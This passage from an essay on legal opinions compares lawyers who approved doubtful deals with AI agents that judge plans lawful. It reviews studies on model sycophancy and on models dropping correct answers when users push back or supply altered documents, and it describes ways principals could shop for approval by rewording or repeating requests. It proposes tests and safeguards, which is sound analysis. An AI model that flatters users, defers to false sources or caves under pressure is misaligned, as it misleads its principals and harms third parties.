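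Some lawyers avoid finding out whether the facts behind their opinions are true. Johannemann told the court that he had turned a blind eye. Andrews & Kurth asked Enron a question about early repayment, apparently never got an answer, and kept writing opinions for the company. Lawyers who avoid the facts this way still sincerely believe their letters, but one more question might change their minds. Circular 230 now requires reasonable efforts to find the facts, so it can reach these lawyers without proof of what they knew.

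Court records probably exaggerate how often lawyers knew their opinions were wrong, because prosecutors choose cases in which the files show they knew. Lawyers who convinced themselves that their opinions were right leave files that look like honest advice, and at worst they face negligence claims.

The narrow letters need neither explanation. A lawyer at Vinson & Elkins could believe every sentence of a true-issuance opinion, and Linklaters may have been right about English law. A lawyer who was more objective about her conclusion would write the same letter, because its weakness is the question she agreed to answer.

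## What the record predicts for AI agents that sign off on legality

An AI legal sign-off is an AI system's conclusion that a plan, whether a person's or its own, is lawful, which lets the plan go ahead. An AI agent carries out tasks on a computer for someone else, its principal. An agent that moves money, signs contracts or files tax forms constantly runs into legal questions. If a lawyer reviewed each one, the principal would lose most of the time the agent saves, so AI systems will probably answer many of them.

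In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings, above all in government, the law should require AI agents to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. They expect future agents to find the applicable law, reason about it, follow changes in it and consult lawyers in hard cases. Such an agent would in effect write legal opinions on its own plans, much as the lawyers at Jenkens & Gilchrist approved shelters they had designed. The proposal depends on developers building agents that put the law ahead of the principal's wishes, as lawyers already had a duty to do.

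Lawyers and their clients already use large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, for legal work. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) note in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* that companies have built a fast-growing range of legal products on the leading models, and that the American Bar Association points lawyers to them for help with briefs.

A lawsuit in Illinois shows how a client can turn to a chatbot after a lawyer refuses to help. According to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree*, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the settlement, and he declined because she had signed a release. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the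 case, which Nippon alleges ChatGPT drafted. She then made dozens of other filings. Nippon is now suing OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, and wants the court to bar it from practising law in Illinois. Like the American firms that turned Lehman down, Dela Torre's lawyer couldn't stop his client from seeking a more favourable answer elsewhere.

### Asking the same model again

The cases showed four ways to get a favourable letter: choosing the writer, choosing the question, supplying the facts and paying for the answer. A client who shops among law firms pays for each opinion and waits for it, but a principal could put one question to an AI system 1,000 times in an afternoon. If each answer cost ten cents, the search would cost $100, compared with the $800,000 PwC charged Chesapeake for one opinion.

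The table uses the earlier example of a plan with a 35% chance of surviving in court, where estimates of that chance have a standard deviation of 10 points. It shows the probability that at least one answer puts the odds above 50%, enough for a "more likely than not" opinion, or above 70%, the bottom of the range Philip Cook gave for a "should" opinion.

| Times asked | Above 50%, independent answers | Above 70%, independent answers | Above 50%, one model | Above 70%, one model |
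|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.02% | 7% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.2% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 2% | 23% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 21% | 31% | 0.5% |

If the answers are independent, a single request has about one chance in 4,300 of producing an estimate above 70%. The chance of at least one such estimate among 1,000 answers is 21% (1 − 0.999767¹⁰⁰⁰).

But answers from one model aren't independent, because they all come from the same training. On any given plan they cluster around a typical estimate, and asking again changes only how far the answer falls from that estimate. The two right-hand columns are based on a guess that the typical estimate accounts for 90% of the variance and the scatter around it for 10%, though any large share for the typical estimate has a similar effect. With that split, asking 1,000 times raises the chance of getting at least one "more likely than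 not" answer from 7% to 31%, whereas independent answers would make one almost certain.

Because a model tends to give similar answers each time, asking it repeatedly is a less effective way to shop for approval, but the similarity also removes a protection. Among human lawyers, 14 in 15 refuse to sign for the weak plan, so the client has to find one who will. Under the table's assumptions, a model's typical estimate is above 50% for about 6% of weak plans, and it will approve those plans more often than not for every principal who asks. A second copy of the same model, used as a reviewer, will usually agree with the first.

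Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured how often language models give conflicting answers to the same legal question. They took 500 American appeals on which the judges had split, had a model summarise the facts and each side's arguments, and asked three leading models of 2024 which party should win. Each model answered each question 20 times with randomness set to zero. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert compared pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in how they weighed the arguments, as honest lawyers' opinions also do.

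If a model favours the client in 6 of 20 answers, ten requests have a 97% chance of producing at least one answer the client can use. On the questions where Claude 3.5 gave the same answer 20 times, asking again would help the client much less, but 20 identical answers don't rule out a rare exception. An answer that turns up on average once in 100 requests has an 18% chance of appearing in 20 requests and is almost certain to appear in 1,000.

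Larger and more recent models are fairly consistent. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 model set-ups on 15 split appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. When the models saw only the facts and the legal issue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its more common answer 97% of the time, GPT-5.1 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92%. These figures count answers, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme counted questions, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the models have improved.

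Presenting a case differently changed verdicts more often than repeating the question did. When Suttle and Lillis gave the models an argument for each side and then swapped the order of the parties, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 11% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 17% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 18%. The smallest GPT-5 model, on its lowest reasoning setting, changed its verdict in 58%. The order of the arguments has no legal significance, and a principal can easily try both.

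A principal can also switch models. The three models in the 500-case test agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers, but with the real court on only 46% to 54%, so a second company's model is less than a full second opinion. Models do differ in how lenient they are. *LEXam* (2025) found that GPT-4o was the most generous grader of law exam answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were stricter. A principal could learn which model is lenient and go straight to it, as issuers can with credit rating agencies.

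### Narrow questions and convenient facts

A narrow question will probably limit an AI system's answer much as it limited Vinson & Elkins's. If a principal asks only whether a standard contract transfers ownership under English law, a model can give the same answer as Linklaters and may well be right. Using agents also makes it easier to narrow the question, because principals often divide a large task among several of them. One agent could form a company, another could issue an interest in it, and a third could report the proceeds. Each might correctly conclude that its own step was lawful without any of them reviewing the whole deal.

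This prediction rests on the cases, not on experiments with models. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of how models interpret legal language, notes that the 500-case test asked which party should win overall, not a focused question about the meaning of a text. Models may be more stable on focused questions, in which case narrowing the question would be a more reliable method for a principal than repeating it.

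The evidence on supplied material is better. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it. Seven models answered each question three times: without documents, with the genuine texts, and with altered texts. The alterations changed a date, an exception or the relation between two laws, and pointed toward a wrong answer without stating it. The prompt allowed the models to disregard material that looked misleading. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the models. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

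| Model | No documents | Genuine documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

The better a model did with the genuine documents, the more its score fell with the altered ones. Altering only a fifth of the text lowered the score of a smaller version of GPT-OSS from 88.4% correct to 35.7%.

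Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority. The pattern is real but uneven. The smallest Qwen model did worse on altered texts than the next size up, and the models also differ in their makers and training. Following an official-looking text is not always a mistake, since the models could not look up the originals. The test therefore reasonably resembles the situation of an agent whose principal controls its files. Johannemann knew that the trades in his letters were coordinated, but an agent that sees only the statement "not coordinated" has no reason to doubt it and may approve the plan without giving a court any evidence of bad faith.

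Arguments alone are less effective than altered sources, at least against the strongest models. In another experiment, Suttle and Lillis first recorded how a model decided a case on the facts, then asked again in a new conversation with a persuasive argument for the other side only. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in 7% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and GPT-5.1 in 17%. Among models that anyone can download, DeepSeek's reasoning model changed its answer in 74% of trials and Qwen3 32B in 93%. A company that runs its own model to keep client data private may therefore be choosing one that is easier to persuade.

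### User approval in place of a fee

An AI model earns nothing from a deal, so it has no equivalent of Daugerdas's 70%. If it favors its principal, that bias probably comes from training. Developers adjust models partly according to which answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer agreement. The resulting tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong is called sycophancy.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers on personal questions. The models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than people did. In 2,000 posts from an internet forum where members had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received agreeable advice became more convinced that they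 were right. They also rated that advice about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

These were quarrels among friends and relatives, not tax plans, but a developer that trains on such ratings will also reward agreement on legal questions unless it takes care not to. One developer has already rewarded agreement by accident. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and *It agrees because you pushed back* reports that the company blamed the excessive weight it had given to user approval.

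A user's approval doesn't grow with the size of the deal, unlike Daugerdas's percentage fee, which rose with the size of the false loss. Approval is more like the repeat business that Enron gave Vinson & Elkins, or like credit rating agencies' catering to issuers, which moved the average rating toward what they wanted.

Evidence from legal questions suggests that simple disagreement is more effective than claimed credentials at getting models to abandon correct answers. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested models on 180 mostly American legal questions, then pressed them to change their answers without offering any legal support. Over 6,305 exchanges, the models abandoned a correct answer in 62.1% of cases. The model that best resisted users who claimed to be attorneys gave way on 70.7% of questions when the user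 simply disagreed. Another model ranked second-safest on a standard test but kept its correct answers through a series of challenges on fewer than 7% of questions. A principal who is told "no" by an AI agent may therefore be able to get a "yes" by sending another message instead of finding another adviser.

Other results are more encouraging, because they show that models do not always give way to a user who pushes back. When Suttle and Lillis put the one-sided argument to a model as a reply to its own earlier answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 55% of trials, compared with 11% in a new conversation. But GPT-5.1 changed its answer less often in this form, in 11% of trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 10%.

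In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) asked four models to settle a factual bet between the user and a friend, using 100 questions and 50 repetitions of each prompt. All four favoured the user when nobody else stood to lose, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Mistral Large overcorrected against the user when the friend would lose the bet. A permissive opinion also has a loser, such as the tax office in the German trades or Enron's creditors. But the principal's request will rarely mention the loser, so models may not make this correction unless someone adds that party to the question.

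Sycophancy also depends on how a request is worded. *It agrees because you pushed back* cites an April 2026 finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that models show almost no sycophancy when a user asks a question, and markedly more when the user asserts the same claim. Chang (2026) improved models' answers to causal questions under pressure without retraining them. The paper, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, attributes much of the failure to how models present answers rather than to missing knowledge. If that holds for law, a model's sycophancy is easier to correct than the biases of a lawyer who has spent years on a client's side.

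### No licence to lose

A lawyer who signs a bad letter can lose her licence or go to prison. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 40 scholars in Cambridge, AI agents that merely do what their principals intend would by default lack the fear of prison, concern for reputation, personal morality and wish to avoid litigation that restrain people.

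Tax advisers are more careful when a mistake could hurt them, and an AI agent faces no such danger. The cases suggest that losing this deterrent matters, but less than it might seem. The threat of prison did not stop Daugerdas or Johannemann, and it does little to deter a lawyer who has persuaded herself that her letter is right.

Courts can still hold the people and companies behind an agent liable. Some participants in the workshop thought that rules like those making employers liable for their employees would give private companies adequate incentives. Others doubted this because companies insure against such claims, and insurers do not seem to have improved security in the comparable field of cybersecurity. O'Keefe and colleagues add that an agent's lawless behaviour may be hard to detect, and that government immunities weaken lawsuits where the danger is greatest.

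The developer's reputation is at stake too. A developer has much more control over its model than Jenkens's leaders had over the Chicago office, because it trains the model and can test it before release. Whether it uses that control depends partly on whether customers prefer strict or agreeable models.

### Predictions that could fail

Each of the four ways gives a prediction that an experiment could refute. The last two rows of the table are about payment, with user approval in place of the fee. The test of the principal's wishes comes from the Stanford post, which also recommends changing a fact that should matter to check that the answer changes too.

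| Prediction | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak plans gain approval if the principal rewords the request | Submit plans that independent lawyers consider weak, first in one wording and then in 50 | About as many plans gain approval with 50 wordings as with one |
| A narrow question hides the flaw in a plan | Ask about one lawful step of an unlawful plan, then about the whole plan | The agent raises the flaw equally often |
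| False statements win approval | State a false purpose that other files contradict | The agent finds the contradiction and refuses |
| The principal's wishes change the answer | Submit the same facts twice, once with a hint of the answer the principal wants | Approval rates match |
| Training on user approval makes sign-offs more permissive | Train one copy of a model on principals' ratings and another on grades from lawyers who don't know what the principals want | Both copies approve weak plans equally often |

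The predictions about false statements and narrow questions seem the most reliable, since those methods worked even on lawyers who may have been honest and careful. The prediction about rewording is the least reliable for the strongest models, which already resist repetition and one-sided arguments fairly well. The newest models in these studies date from early 2026, and companies have since released stronger ones that may resist better. The cases don't support a clear prediction about penalties, because every lawyer in them faced some.

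These tests should include long conversations, because the model that ranked second-safest when it faced one challenge at a time did badly under a series of them. A short test could therefore lead to approval of the wrong system, which matters for O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal that government agents reach a minimum score for following the law before deployment.

### Safeguards and the cases behind them

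Enron is the best argument for fixing the question a legal opinion must answer, because a true-issuance opinion didn't address the point the accounting depended on. If the people who rely on an AI sign-off write the question, the principal can't substitute an easier one. They should also ask about the whole plan, not only the step one agent performs.

A fixed question would have helped less in the Lehman case, because Linklaters may have answered the relevant question correctly. A system that checks only legality would be correct to pass such a deal, but it would miss the problem unless someone also asked whether the accounts would mislead their readers. Detailed rules can also backfire, as they did after the Treasury prescribed the contents of tax opinions in 2005 and lawyers used disclaimers to avoid many of the requirements. A principal could likewise describe a plan so that the fixed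 question seems not to apply.

Checking facts would have mattered most in the Freshfields case. Johannemann assumed that the two sides had not coordinated, and an AI system could quickly check that assumption against thousands of trading records, which few law firms would do for an opinion. It could also ask Jenkens's clients whether the statements about business purpose in the firm's letters were true, which Daugerdas refused to do.

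The results on altered documents show that checking a principal's claims against files the principal supplied proves little. The system needs sources that the principal can't edit, such as the bank's own records or the official text of a law. Even those sources can't reveal a fact that the principal keeps out of every record, whether the reviewer is a lawyer or an AI system. Enron's promise to support Citigroup's equity in Bacchus, for example, would not have appeared in them because Enron made it orally.

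A record of every request and refusal would deal with opinion shopping. Nothing in Linklaters' letter indicated that Lehman had failed to find an American firm to support its accounting. An AI provider can log requests automatically, whereas a law firm has duties of confidentiality and little reason to publicise a refusal. If an auditor can see that a plan received 7 favourable answers in 100 attempts, those 7 will not mislead her. The log would also show whether the principal had changed the facts between attempts, as Johannemann did when he removed the short sales from his revised letters.

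The log fails if the principal tries 1,000 versions on a private copy of the model and submits the one that works as his only official request. To prevent this, the reviewing system should put the question in its own words and gather its own facts, so that a rehearsed wording is of little use. Logging may also make honest clients hesitate to ask frank questions if an auditor or a tax office can read them later. A provider could reduce this problem by disclosing only the requests that concern a plan the principal carries out.

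Several of the cases support using a reviewer that the party seeking approval neither chooses nor rates. Enron chose Vinson & Elkins to review deals the firm had worked on, and PwC collected its fee only if Chesapeake's deal closed. In an AI system, the comparable mistakes would be letting the planning agent pick its reviewer, or training the reviewer on ratings from the people whose plans it judges.

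The reviewer should also see the arguments for both sides at once. Kim and Khashabi's *Challenging the Evaluator* found that models endorse a user's counterargument more readily when it arrives as a follow-up message than when they evaluate both arguments together. Auditors who learned a partner's opinion before reading the evidence showed a similar weakness. So the reviewer should start in a new conversation that leaves out the planning agent's conclusion and any sign of what the principal hopes to hear.

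Using another company's model as reviewer helps, though less than a different lawyer would if models agree on three-quarters of hard cases. *LEXam* used several models as graders and took the lowest score. Applied to sign-offs, this method would reverse opinion shopping, because the principal would need every reviewer to approve. With three independent reviewers instead of one, the chance that a plan averaging 35% passes falls from 7% to 0.03%. The chance that a sound plan, averaging 65%, passes also falls, from 93% to 81%. Both effects are smaller if the reviewers tend to agree.

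Principals whose sound plans are refused will therefore need someone to appeal to, and O'Keefe and colleagues already expect agents to consult lawyers in hard cases. The Stanford post proposes referring a user to a lawyer whenever she already has one or has a final judgment against her, and both were true of Dela Torre. But if the principal chooses and pays the lawyer, the original problem returns. Someone else should appoint the lawyer who hears the appeal, and that lawyer should see the earlier refusals before answering.
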